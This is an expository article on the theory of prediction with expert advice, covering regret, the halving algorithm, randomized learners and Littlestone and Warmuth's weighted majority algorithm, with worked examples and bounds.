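# Prediction with expert advice: weighted majority, aggregating strategies and the randomized learner

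## The guessing game and the randomized learner

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in the theory of machine learning and repeated games. A learner guesses a sequence of yes-or-no answers one at a time. Before each guess, n experts each recommend an answer. The goal is for the learner to err only slightly more often than the best expert.

In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the main textbook of the field, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) allow any mechanism to generate the answers, including one that reacts to the forecaster's behaviour. Guarantees in this theory therefore hold for every sequence and do not depend on a correct model. Classical statistics instead treats a sequence as the output of a stable random process and estimates that process from the past to make predictions.

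Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, introduce the problem with a weather example. Each morning you must predict whether it will rain, and you may first consult a fixed panel of forecasters. The experts need not be people or predict well. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, considered a pool of prediction programs, such as several copies of one program with different settings, when nobody knows which setting suits the data.

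### One round, then three

A round has a strict order, which Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, set out as follows:

1. Each of the n experts announces 0 or 1.
2. The learner announces a number p between 0 and 1, its probability of guessing 1.
3. The adversary reveals the answer y, which is 0 or 1, and the learner loses |y − p|.

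The adversary is whoever picks the answers, and in the worst case it picks the experts' advice too. A bound that holds against a malicious adversary also holds when the answers come from something that isn't malicious, such as the weather.

Here is a short game with three experts, A, B and C.

| Round | A | B | C | Learner's p | Answer y | Learner's loss | Experts who err |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
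| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | A, B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | B, C |

In round 1 two of the three experts say 1 and the learner leans slightly toward 1, but the answer is 0. Only C was right. In round 2 C and B both say 1, so the learner predicts 0.8 and loses 0.2. In round 3 B and C both say 0, so the learner predicts 0.3, but the answer is 1. The learner has now lost a total of 1.5, while A and B have each erred twice and C has erred once. The values of p in the table follow no particular rule, and the problem is to find a good one.

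### What p means

Suppose the learner tosses a biased coin that shows 1 with probability p, and guesses whatever the coin shows. If the answer y is 1, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. If y is 0, the guess is wrong with probability p. In both cases the probability of a mistake is |y − p|. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so adding these probabilities over all rounds gives the expected number of mistakes. The actual number varies from run to run. If p is 1/2 in each of 100 rounds, the expected number is 50, and the actual number is usually within about five of that. For a deterministic learner, p is always 0 or 1, so the sum is the actual number of mistakes.

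The adversary sees p before it chooses y, but it does not see the coin. Filmus and colleagues take this to express the adversary's ignorance of the learner's internal randomness. The adversary may own a copy of the learner's program and compute every p to the last digit, and it still cannot foresee a toss that has not happened. If it could, it would reveal the opposite of whatever the coin showed, the learner would err in every round, and p would be an empty number. As things stand, the most it can inflict in one round is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the learner can hold that down to 1/2 by announcing 1/2. (Adversaries that do see the coin, or that react to the learner's past guesses, raise separate questions.)

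Another way to read p is as a graded forecast, such as a 60 per cent chance of rain, scored by its distance from the outcome. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues begin with graded forecasts and bring in the coin toss only to explain why the distance is a sensible score. Littlestone and Warmuth treat the two readings as separate algorithms. Both compute a weighted average of the experts' advice, but one guesses 1 with that probability and the other announces the average itself. The loss has the same formula in both cases, so a bound on the sum of |y − p| covers both. Shalev-Shwartz (2008) notes in *Online Prediction* that using p also allows the learner to apply convex optimization methods, because the expected loss is linear in p over a continuous range, whereas a yes-or-no guess leaves only two options.

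However, the graded forecast should not be read as an honest statement of belief, because under this score anyone with a settled probability above one half minimizes expected loss by announcing 1. For example, a forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.7 expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 by announcing 0.7, but only 0.3 by announcing 1. Announcing something like 0.6 makes sense in the guessing game because the opponent picks the answer after seeing p, and a middling p limits the worst-case loss.

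### Why the best expert is the yardstick

No learner can guarantee fewer than T/2 expected mistakes over T rounds. If the adversary chooses each answer by tossing a fair coin, a learner that announces p loses p half the time and 1 − p the other half, which averages 1/2 per round whatever p is. A learner that ignores all advice and announces 1/2 each time achieves the best possible guarantee, because it never expects more than T/2 mistakes against any adversary. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call a naive worst-case analysis of this kind "fruitless".

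The learner is measured against the experts. On a sequence that looks random to everyone, the learner does badly, but so do the experts, provided there are not too many of them, so the learner loses little by comparison. The difficult sequences contain a pattern that one expert has caught, and the learner has to notice quickly which expert is doing well. The learner's regret is its expected number of mistakes minus the number made by the best expert, meaning the one with the fewest mistakes at the end of the game. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain that the quantity is called regret because it measures how much the forecaster regrets, in hindsight, not having followed that expert. A learner with low regret will still do poorly if every expert does.

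In the three-round game above, the regret is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The adversary could have raised it to 1.1 by revealing 0 in round 3. The learner would then have lost 0.3 instead of 0.7 in that round, but C would have finished without a mistake. To make the regret large, an adversary must increase the learner's loss while keeping at least one expert's loss low, and these two aims often conflict.

### Two experts who never agree

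Suppose there are two experts, A, who predicts 1 in every round, and B, who predicts 0. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out each guess in advance and reveal the opposite, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. Exactly one of A and B is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to T, and the better of the two makes at most T/2. The regret is therefore at least T/2 for any deterministic learner. Elad Hazan's *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimization for machine learning state the same result as a theorem: if the best expert makes L mistakes, with L at most T/2, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 2L.

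Shalev-Shwartz calls this Cover's impossibility result, after the information theorist Thomas Cover, and Filmus and colleagues cite Cover's 1965 paper for the conclusion that learners must randomize. Deterministic learners cannot guarantee low regret, which here means regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the learner's error rate approaches the best expert's. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine report the same constraint from the theory of repeated games. In *Conditional Universal Consistency* they discuss rules that guarantee a player, whatever the opponent does, an average payoff as high as if the player had known the long-run frequencies of the outcomes from the start. All such rules must randomize in at least some situations.

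The argument depends on both experts being allowed to keep making mistakes. If one of them had to be right every time, the learner would know which expert to trust after the adversary contradicted it once, so a deterministic learner would make at most one mistake.

Randomizing is necessary but does not by itself produce low regret. A learner that always announces 1/2 makes T/2 mistakes on average, and if expert A is always right, the regret is again T/2. The learner has to adjust p to the evidence, and the most natural rule, which is to start at 1/2 and then announce the fraction of past answers that were 1, also fails. Suppose the adversary reveals 100 zeros followed by 200 ones. Expert A, who always says 1, makes 100 mistakes. The learner loses almost nothing on the zeros but adjusts too slowly to the ones, and it ends with about 110.7 expected mistakes, a regret of 10.7. With 1,000 zeros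 and 2,000 ones the regret is about 99, so it grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game. Shalev-Shwartz notes that some algorithms keep the expected regret to the order of √T. At that rate, a game ten times as long has only about three times the regret.

### Rounding, and a factor of two

How much can a learner gain by randomizing? Write M for the best mistake bound that any randomized learner can guarantee in some version of the game, and M_D for the best that a deterministic learner can guarantee in the same version. Then

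M ≤ M_D ≤ 2M.

The left-hand inequality holds because a deterministic learner is a randomized learner that announces only 0 and 1. For the right-hand inequality, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2022) give what they call the classic proof in an earlier, longer version of their paper. From any randomized learner, we can build a deterministic copy that computes the same p in every round and guesses 0 if p is at most 1/2, and 1 otherwise. When the copy errs, either the answer was 1 and p was at most 1/2, so the original lost 1 − p, which is at least 1/2, or the answer was 0 and p was above 1/2, so the original lost p, which is more than 1/2. The original therefore loses at least 1/2 every time the copy errs, so the copy's number of mistakes is at most twice the original's total loss.

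The construction works because p depends only on the advice and the past answers, so the copy can compute p without tossing a coin. In the three-round game, the copy guesses 1, 1 and 0 and makes two mistakes, which is within the limit of 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Both ends of the range occur. With a single expert who errs at most k times, the best learner of either kind copies the expert, and M and M_D both equal k. With two experts, one of whom never errs, a deterministic learner may have to make one mistake, when the experts first disagree. A randomized learner announces 1/2 in that round, makes half a mistake in expectation, and from then on can follow the expert who never errs.

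Filmus and colleagues warn against ignoring a factor of two here, as computer scientists often do with constant factors. In a yes-or-no game, anyone can achieve an error rate of 50 per cent by tossing a fair coin, without any advice. A randomized learner that errs in 25 per cent of rounds has therefore benefited from its experts, but the rounding argument guarantees only that its deterministic copy errs in at most 50 per cent, which is no better than the coin. With weaker experts, the guarantee can be worse than the coin: if the best expert errs in 30 per cent of rounds, a bound of twice its mistakes allows an error rate of 60 per cent.

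### Where the game came from

Several fields arrived at this game separately. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi trace it to 1950s work on repeated decisions by David Blackwell, James Hannan, Herbert Robbins and others, who used randomization to get small regret where it would otherwise be impossible. Fudenberg and Levine credit Blackwell in 1956 and Hannan in 1957 with the first rules that compete with the long-run frequencies. Hannan had been an army meteorologist in the Second World War, and *A Conversation with James Hannan* notes the coincidence that the later strategies apply to selecting the best forecaster. That research became widely recognized only late in Hannan's career.

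Cover contributed a conference paper, "Behavior of Sequential Predictors of Binary Sequences". Researchers usually date it to 1965, although Stanford University's *Publications of Thomas M. Cover* gives September 1966. In *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, Calder and Drenska (2026) credit Cover with solving the two-expert game exactly.

Computer scientists approached the problem differently. Littlestone and Warmuth name two forerunners of their work. In 1972 Barzdin and Freivalds studied voting among the functions in an infinite list that had made no mistakes so far. They showed that if the i-th function is always right, a learner need make only slightly more than log₂ i mistakes. In 1988 DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman worked with experts who announce probabilities, and combined their forecasts into a single one that gives the observed data nearly as high a probability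 as the best expert does.

Littlestone and Warmuth's algorithm first appeared in 1989, and the journal version in 1994. It still works when every expert makes mistakes, whereas simple elimination would eventually remove them all. Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalized both their method and the Bayesian rule to a decision maker with a pool of strategies. This early work focused mostly on the ratio between the learner's loss and the best expert's. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues believed that their paper gave the first precise bounds on the difference, which later writers call regret. According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, researchers in the different fields did not see how much they could learn from one another until the mid-1990s.

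### Two ways to limit the game

If the game can go on forever and every expert can keep making mistakes, an adversary can push the learner's expected number of mistakes above any bound. The best possible guarantee is therefore only meaningful if the adversary is limited, and the literature has two main ways of doing this.

One way is to cap the mistakes of the best expert. The learner knows a number k, and the adversary must choose its answers so that at least one expert errs at most k times. Even if the game never ends, the learner can guarantee a finite total of mistakes that depends only on n and k. The other way is to fix the number of rounds, T, and announce it in advance. The experts may then err as often as the adversary likes. The best guarantee on the learner's raw mistake count is then T/2, which is useless, so the quantity to study is regret. Calder and Drenska describe further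 stopping rules, including a game that ends with a fixed probability after every round. A learner that knows neither k nor T can start with a small guess at whichever number it needs, double the guess whenever it proves too small, and restart its algorithm each time.

Filmus and colleagues proved that an adversary under a cap k can force nearly the full expected number of mistakes in a game with roughly two rounds for each expected mistake. It does not need a much longer game in which the learner errs, say, once in a thousand rounds.

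We can compare guarantees using an example with n = 16 experts, the best of whom makes at most k = 10 mistakes. The argument about two opposed experts gives a lower bound on the learner's mistakes. The adversary splits the experts into two camps of eight that always contradict each other, and plays 21 rounds. The camps' mistakes add up to 21, so the members of one camp make at most ten each, as required. If the adversary always contradicts a deterministic learner, that learner makes 21 mistakes. If the adversary instead chooses each answer by tossing a fair coin, a randomized learner makes 10.5 mistakes in expectation. Both bounds are weak because this adversary uses its sixteen experts as if there were only two.

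Naive learners do far worse than the floor. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always announces 1/2 makes 50 mistakes on average. A learner that copies a randomly chosen expert in each round can do even worse. If the best expert makes ten mistakes and the other fifteen are always wrong, this learner makes (15 × 100 + 10)/16, or about 94, mistakes on average. Over a million rounds, with the best expert still making ten mistakes, both learners make hundreds of thousands.

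## When one expert never errs: halving and its randomized version

Suppose that k = 0, so at least one of the n experts never errs. The learner knows that such an expert exists but not which one. A single mistake rules an expert out, so the learner only has to keep track of the survivors, the experts who have not yet erred.

The halving algorithm guesses whatever the majority of survivors say, and guesses either way if they tie. When the guess is wrong, at least half of the survivors were wrong too, and they drop out. After m mistakes, at most n/2^m survivors remain. The perfect expert is always one of them, so n/2^m is at least 1 and m is at most log₂ n. With 16 experts the learner makes at most four mistakes, and with a million it makes at most 19. Experts who are wrong also drop out in rounds where the learner guesses correctly.

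Littlestone and Warmuth credit the halving method to Barzdin and Freivalds and to Dana Angluin, and they trace its name to a 1988 paper by Littlestone. It is their weighted majority algorithm with β = 0, so one mistake reduces an expert's weight to zero.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes. Let k be the whole-number part of log₂ n, so that 2^k is at most n. The adversary picks a group of 2^k experts and ignores the rest. In each round, half of the group predicts 1 and the other half predicts 0, and the adversary reveals the opposite of the learner's guess. The half that was right becomes the new group. After k rounds, the group has shrunk to one expert, who has never erred, and the learner has made k mistakes. With 16 experts, the group shrinks from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the learner errs four times.

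The splits have to be nearly even for this to work. If the 16 experts divide 9 to 7 and the minority is right, seven survive. If those seven then divide 4 to 3, the remaining three divide 2 to 1, and the minority is right both times, one expert is left after three mistakes.

### How far to lean toward the majority

A randomized learner can at best halve the deterministic mistake bound, by the rounding argument of the previous section. It can achieve this, guaranteeing at most log₄ n = ½ log₂ n expected mistakes.

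We can see how by giving the learner an allowance of log₄ S further expected mistakes whenever S survivors remain. The allowance starts at log₄ n and reaches zero when one survivor is left. If the learner's expected mistakes in each round never exceed the drop in the allowance, they total at most log₄ n.

Let r be the share of survivors who say 1, and suppose first that r is neither 0 nor 1.

- If the answer is 1, the learner loses 1 − p and rS experts survive. The allowance falls by log₄(1/r), so the learner needs 1 − p ≤ log₄(1/r).
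- If the answer is 0, the learner loses p and (1 − r)S experts survive. The allowance falls by log₄(1/(1 − r)), so the learner needs p ≤ log₄(1/(1 − r)).

Together these conditions require

1 − log₄(1/r) ≤ p ≤ log₄(1/(1 − r)).

Some p satisfies both if the left-hand side is no larger than the right-hand side. This rearranges to log₄(1/(r(1 − r))) ≥ 1, or equivalently r(1 − r) ≤ 1/4, which always holds because r(1 − r) = 1/4 − (r − 1/2)². The lower limit is never above 1 and the upper limit is never below 0, so the range still contains a valid p when restricted to values between 0 and 1. If r is 0 or 1, the survivors, who include the perfect expert, are unanimous, so the learner agrees with them and loses nothing.

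Here is the range of safe values, rounded to two decimals, when 16 experts survive.

| Survivors who say 1 | Share r | Lowest safe p | Highest safe p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the survivors split evenly, p must be 1/2. Once r reaches 3/4, the learner can safely set p = 1 and stop randomizing. For example, if 12 of the 16 survivors say 1 and are wrong, a learner that announced 1 makes one mistake. Only four experts are then left, so the allowance falls from 2 to 1, a drop equal to the learner's loss. By symmetry, the learner can announce 0 when r is 1/4 or less.

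Karlin and Peres (2017), in *Game Theory, Alive*, prove the log₄ n bound for a learner that follows the majority with the lowest safe probability. They describe this rule as a compromise between two simpler ones. Halving sets p = 1 whenever most survivors say 1, which is too high when the majority is smaller than three quarters. Copying a randomly chosen survivor sets p = r, which the table shows is below the lowest safe p for every majority that is not unanimous.

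The same argument would not work with a logarithm to a base larger than 4. When the survivors split evenly, half of them remain whichever answer is correct, and one of the two answers gives the learner a loss of at least 1/2. The allowance must therefore fall by at least 1/2 whenever the number of survivors halves. A logarithm to base 4 falls by exactly 1/2, and one to a larger base falls by less.

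An adversary can also force this loss. It uses the same group of 2^a experts and splits it evenly in each round, but now chooses the answer by a fair coin toss. Any learner then makes an average of a/2 mistakes over a rounds, while one expert has made none. When n is a power of two, a/2 equals log₄ n, so neither side can do better. With 16 experts the value is exactly 2, compared with 4 for a deterministic learner.

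### Exact values for two, three and four experts

For other values of n, the two bounds differ slightly. With three experts, the coin-tossing adversary forces 1/2, while the learner's guarantee is log₄ 3, or about 0.79. A recursion on the number of survivors gives the exact value.

Write V(s) for the minimax value with s survivors, so that V(1) = 0. Suppose the adversary makes j of them say 1 and the other s − j say 0, with at least one on each side. Under best play afterwards, the learner's total loss from this round on is 1 − p + V(j) if the answer is 1, and p + V(s − j) if the answer is 0. These two numbers add up to 1 + V(j) + V(s − j) whatever p is. The larger of them is therefore at least half that sum, and the learner achieves exactly half by choosing the p that makes them equal. (If V(j) and V(s − j) differ by more than 1, no p between 0 and 1 does this. The learner then sides outright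 with the camp that has the larger V, and the adversary gains nothing from such a split.) The adversary picks the best split, so

V(s) = the largest value of ½ (1 + V(j) + V(s − j)) over all splits.

The first values follow quickly:

- V(2) = ½ (1 + 0 + 0) = 1/2.
- V(3) = ½ (1 + V(2) + V(1)) = ½ (1 + 1/2 + 0) = 3/4.
- V(4) = ½ (1 + V(2) + V(2)) = 1. The alternative split, three against one, gives only ½ (1 + 3/4 + 0) = 7/8.

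With three survivors, two of whom say 1, the best p is 3/4. If the answer is 1, the learner loses 1/4 now and expects to lose another 1/2 in later rounds with the two experts who remain. If the answer is 0, it loses 3/4 now and nothing afterwards.

Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, show that splitting the survivors as evenly as possible is always optimal for the adversary, and they derive a formula for every n. Filmus and colleagues obtain the same formula from a more general one about trees, which a later section covers. Write n as (1 + α)2^a, where a is a whole number and α is at least 0 and less than 1. Then

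V(n) = (a + α)/2.

The value equals log₄ n when n is a power of two and is linear in n between those points. For 12 experts, a = 3 and α = 1/2, so the value is 1.75, while log₄ 12 is about 1.79. The simple bound log₄ n never exceeds the value by more than about 0.04.

A deterministic learner with three experts can guarantee at most one mistake, so randomizing saves only a quarter there.

### Choosing an adviser or using the advice

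Copying a random survivor is the natural strategy for a proper learner, which has to fix the weights with which it picks an expert before it hears the advice. The adversary's best reply is to refute the experts one at a time. In the first round a single expert errs and the learner loses 1/n, the probability that it picked that expert. In the next round it loses 1/(n − 1), and so on until two survivors disagree and it loses 1/2. The total is

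1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n,

which is roughly ln n − 0.42 when n is large. Refuting several experts at once is worse for the adversary. If it removes eight of 16 survivors in one round, the learner loses 8/16 = 0.5. If it removes the same eight in separate rounds, the learner loses 1/16 + 1/15 + ... + 1/9, or about 0.66.

Filmus and colleagues prove that no proper learner can guarantee a smaller loss. In each round, their adversary looks at the weights and makes the survivor with the largest weight wrong and all other survivors right. It also makes every eliminated expert wrong, so the learner loses any weight it leaves on them. With s survivors, the heaviest holds at least 1/s of the survivors' total weight, so the learner loses at least 1/s in that round. Summing 1/s from s = n down to s = 2 gives the same total as before.

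| Experts | Best deterministic learner | Best proper learner | Best randomized learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.38 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6.51 | 5 |

Since log₄ n is about 0.72 ln n, the best proper learner makes about 39 per cent more mistakes than the best unrestricted one when n is very large, but still fewer than halving.

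The unrestricted learner does better because it can use the split in the vote when it chooses p. Suppose the adversary refutes 16 experts one at a time. In the first round 15 experts agree and one dissents. The unrestricted learner predicts with the 15 and loses nothing, and it can keep following the majority without loss until three experts are left. It then loses 1/4 when one of the three dissents and 1/2 when the last two disagree, for a total of 0.75. The proper learner loses 2.38 against the same adversary. If the lone dissenter had been right in the first round, the unrestricted learner would have lost 1, but only the perfect expert would have remained.

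A proper learner has to give each of the 16 experts some weight before it knows whether the coming vote will be 15 to 1 or 8 to 8. The advice shows how many experts each answer would eliminate, which the learner can't tell from the experts' identities alone.

In some problems the learner has no recommendations to combine. Karlin and Peres describe a commuter who chooses one of n routes to work each day and has no way of predicting the traffic, so the commuter can only put probabilities on the routes. In the guessing game, however, a learner that only puts probabilities on the experts, called a proper learner, cannot reach the optimum even in the easiest case. Filmus and colleagues observe that several standard techniques for bounding regret seem tailored to proper learners.

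### When the best expert is almost perfect

Karlin and Peres call the assumption of a perfect expert unrealistic. The learner can do without it by playing the same game in stages and listening only to the current leaders, the experts with the fewest mistakes so far. When the last leader errs, a new stage begins with every expert who is now tied for the fewest mistakes. A learner that uses halving makes at most log₂ n + 1 mistakes per stage, where the extra one allows for the error that ends the stage. If the best expert makes k mistakes, there are k + 1 stages.

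In the running example, with n = 16 and k = 10, this gives 11 × 5 = 55 mistakes for halving and 11 × 3 = 33 expected mistakes for the log₄ n strategy. Karlin and Peres describe the approach as natural but far from optimal. An adversary can force any learner that consults only the leaders to make at least k⌊log₄ n⌋ mistakes in expectation, which is 20 here. Such a learner ignores an expert who is one mistake behind, even though that expert may finish with the best record.

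Brânzei and Peres (journal version 2019) instead keep every expert that has made at most k mistakes, and count how many have made none, one, two and so on. They prove that when k is small compared with log n, the best guarantee is log₄ n plus lower-order terms. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had earlier found the same leading term, but only for yes-or-no answers and without an explicit formula for the next term. Brânzei and Peres also note that the usual bound for multiplicative weights, a method that copies an expert chosen with probability proportional to its weight, has ln n as its leading term, so it is too high by the same 39 per cent.

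Their proof generalizes the allowance argument. The allowance now depends on how many experts have made each number of mistakes. For each possible answer, the learner calculates how far the allowance would fall if that answer were correct. It gives the answer a probability of 1 minus the fall, or 0 if the fall is more than 1, except that the last answer on the list gets the remaining probability. With a perfect expert and two answers, this is the lowest safe p from the table above. The adversary splits each group of experts with the same number of mistakes as evenly as it can and tosses a coin to choose the correct answer.

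The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant times k. For example, with n = 2²⁰ experts (about a million), the value is exactly 10 when one expert is perfect. If the best expert may err once, the bounds of Brânzei and Peres put the value between 11.5 and about 13.9.

With few experts, one permitted mistake matters much more. Brânzei and Peres computed exact values for k = 1, and with two, three and four experts these are 1.75, about 2.09 and about 2.38. The corresponding values with a perfect expert are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The running example is also far outside the range where log₄ n dominates, since log₄ 16 is 2 and k is 10. Brânzei and Peres do give one upper bound that holds for every n and k, namely

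log₄ n + k (log₄ log₂(n + 1) + 4) + 1,

but for n = 16 and k = 10 it comes to about 53, which is worse than the 33 from playing in stages.

Brânzei and Peres also study games with more than two possible answers, such as guessing the next digit in a sequence, and prove that the worst case is still the game with two answers. More answers make a random guess more likely to be wrong, but splitting the experts evenly among them also eliminates more experts in each round. Suppose there are 16 experts, one of whom is perfect. If the adversary splits the surviving experts evenly between two answers, the game lasts four rounds and the learner errs with probability 1/2 in each, for an expected total of 2 mistakes. With four answers, the learner errs with probability 3/4 in each round, but only a quarter of the experts survive each time, so the game ends after two rounds with an expected total of 1.5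 mistakes.

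## Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, deterministic and randomized

Elimination is too harsh when every expert errs sometimes. Littlestone and Warmuth reduce an expert's influence after a mistake and keep the expert in the pool. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner chooses a penalty factor β, which is at least 0 and less than 1. In each round the deterministic learner does the following:

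1. It adds up the weights of the experts who say 1, and separately the weights of those who say 0.
2. It guesses the answer with the larger total, and guesses either way if the totals are equal.
3. When it learns the true answer, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by β.

An expert with j mistakes therefore has weight β^j, and setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm.

Here are six rounds with three experts and β = 1/2. The first three rounds repeat the advice and answers from the short game in the first section. The p column shows the share of the total weight on experts who predict 1, which the randomized version uses.

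| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Advice of A, B, C | p | Guess | Answer | Total weight before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 3 → 2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 2 → 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 → 1 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 → 0.625 |
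| 6 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 → 0.5 |

The learner errs in rounds 1, 3 and 5. C is the best expert with two mistakes, while A and B make three each. In round 5, C outvotes A and B together because it has the better record, but C is wrong.

Littlestone and Warmuth's basic version changes the weights only after rounds in which the learner errs. On this sequence it would make just two mistakes. It would not penalize A for the error in round 2, so in round 5 A and B together would outweigh C. Neither version is better on every sequence, and the bound below holds for both.

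### Following the total weight

The proof needs only one quantity, the total weight W of all the experts, which starts at n. Whenever the learner errs, the experts who were wrong hold at least half of W, since otherwise the learner would have guessed the other way. They keep a fraction β of their weight, so W falls to at most (1 + β)/2 times its previous value. When the learner is right, W may fall but cannot rise. After m mistakes, then,

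W ≤ n ((1 + β)/2)^m.

On the other side, W can never be smaller than the weight of the best expert, which is β^k after k mistakes. Combining the two gives β^k ≤ n ((1 + β)/2)^m, and taking logarithms gives

m ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln n) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

Each mistake by the learner shrinks the total weight W by a fixed proportion. The best expert's weight is part of W and shrinks only when that expert makes a mistake. If the learner made many mistakes and the best expert made few, W would be smaller than the best expert's weight, which is impossible.

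With β = 1/2, every mistake by the learner removes at least a quarter of the total weight. For this case, Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, derives the bound m ≤ 2.41 (k + log₂ n). Doubling the number of experts therefore raises the bound by 2.41, as does one more mistake by the best expert. In the running example, with n = 16 and k = 10, the bound is 2.41 × 14, or about 33.7, so the learner makes at most 33 mistakes, compared with at most 55 when playing the halving algorithm in stages.

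The learner can run the algorithm without knowing k, and the bound holds whatever k turns out to be. Knowing k in advance helps only in choosing the best β.

### Randomizing the vote

The randomized version keeps the same weights but outputs p, the share of the total weight held by experts who predict 1. Following one expert, picked with probability proportional to its weight, also predicts 1 with probability p.

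Let F be the share of the weight held by the experts who turn out to be wrong in a given round. If the answer is 0, they are the experts who said 1, so F = p. If the answer is 1, F = 1 − p. In both cases F is the learner's expected loss. The experts who were wrong lose a fraction 1 − β of their weight, so W changes to

W × (1 − (1 − β)F).

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), each round multiplies W by at most e^(−(1 − β)F). Over the whole game the exponents add up. If E is the learner's total of expected mistakes, the final weight is at most n e^(−(1 − β)E). It is still at least β^k, and so

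E ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β).

At β = 1/2 this bound is 1.39k + 2 ln n. In the running example it is about 19.4 expected mistakes, compared with 33.7 for the deterministic bound.

The two bounds have the same numerator and differ only because their proofs relate the learner's loss to the destroyed weight in different ways. The randomized learner's expected loss in a round is proportional to the share of weight destroyed in that round. The deterministic learner's loss is either 0 or 1 and is only loosely related to that share, as a few cases with β = 1/2 show.

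| Share of weight that was wrong | Share of weight destroyed | Deterministic loss | Randomized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Just over 50% | About 25% | 1 | About 0.5 |
| 90% | 45% | 1 | 0.9 |

An adversary facing the deterministic learner will keep choosing rounds like the middle one, where a full mistake costs the adversary only a quarter of the weight. Charikar uses the same near-even split to explain why randomizing helps. The randomized learner pays for this protection in rounds like the top one, where most of the weight is right and it still loses a little. In the six-round game these effects nearly cancel: the randomized learner expects 2.995 mistakes and the deterministic one makes three. Its advantage lies in the worst case. (Whether it is fair to set an expected number beside a count of actual mistakes is disputed, and a later section covers the dispute.)

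Littlestone and Warmuth also give a proof by areas. If a round reduces the total weight from W to W − d, the learner's expected loss in that round is d/((1 − β)W). This is at most 1/(1 − β) times the area under the curve 1/x from W − d to W. The areas for successive rounds are adjacent, so they add up to the area from the final weight F to the initial weight n, which is ln(n/F).

The learner may make more mistakes in a single game than expected, but Littlestone and Warmuth bound the probability of a large excess. They assume that the learner tosses a fresh coin in every round and that the answers do not depend on the tosses. They prove that if the expected number of mistakes is at most b, then for any a between 0 and 1 the probability of more than (1 + a)b mistakes is at most e^(−a²b/3). With b = 19.4 and a = 1, the chance of 39 or more mistakes is below one in 600. If the learner instead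 drew a single random number before the game and compared it with p in every round, the expected number of mistakes would be the same, but this probability bound would no longer apply.

### Choosing the penalty factor

A small β quickly reduces the weight of bad experts, but it also sharply reduces the best expert's weight after each mistake. With β near 1, the best expert loses little weight per mistake, but the learner takes a long time to identify that expert. Each bound has the form a × k + c × ln n, and raising β lowers a and raises c.

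| β | Deterministic bound | Randomized bound | Running example, deterministic | Running example, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.95k + 2.13 ln n | 1.85k + 1.33 ln n | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.41k + 3.48 ln n | 1.39k + 2 ln n | 33.7 | 19.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.15k + 7.49 ln n | 1.15k + 4 ln n | 42.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.05k + 19.5 ln n | 1.05k + 10 ln n | 74.6 | 38.3 |

For the running example, β = 1/2 is almost ideal, and no other choice improves either bound by more than about 0.3. A larger β is better when the best expert may make more mistakes.

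As β approaches 1, the coefficient of k approaches 2 for the deterministic learner and 1 for the randomized one. Schapire and Dudík (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, interpret the coefficient as a ratio of long-run error rates, because (ln n)/T vanishes as the game gets longer. If the best expert errs in 10 per cent of rounds, setting β = 1/2 limits the long-run error rate to about 24 per cent for the deterministic learner and 14 per cent for the randomized one. With β close to 1, the randomized learner can get arbitrarily close to 10 per cent, but no choice of β guarantees the deterministic learner a rate below 20 per cent.

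Any algorithm for this problem faces such limits, as the two opposed experts of the first section suggest. Littlestone and Warmuth sharpen that lower bound by having the adversary begin as it would against the halving algorithm. With 16 experts, the adversary needs three rounds to narrow the pool to two experts who have not yet erred. It then plays the 21 rounds of the earlier argument with these two. A deterministic learner errs in all 24 rounds. A randomized learner makes at least 12 mistakes in expectation, because in each round the adversary can reveal the answer the learner was less likely to give. The best possible guarantee for the running example is therefore between 24 and 33 mistakes for deterministic learners, and between 12 and 19.4 expected mistakes for randomized ones.

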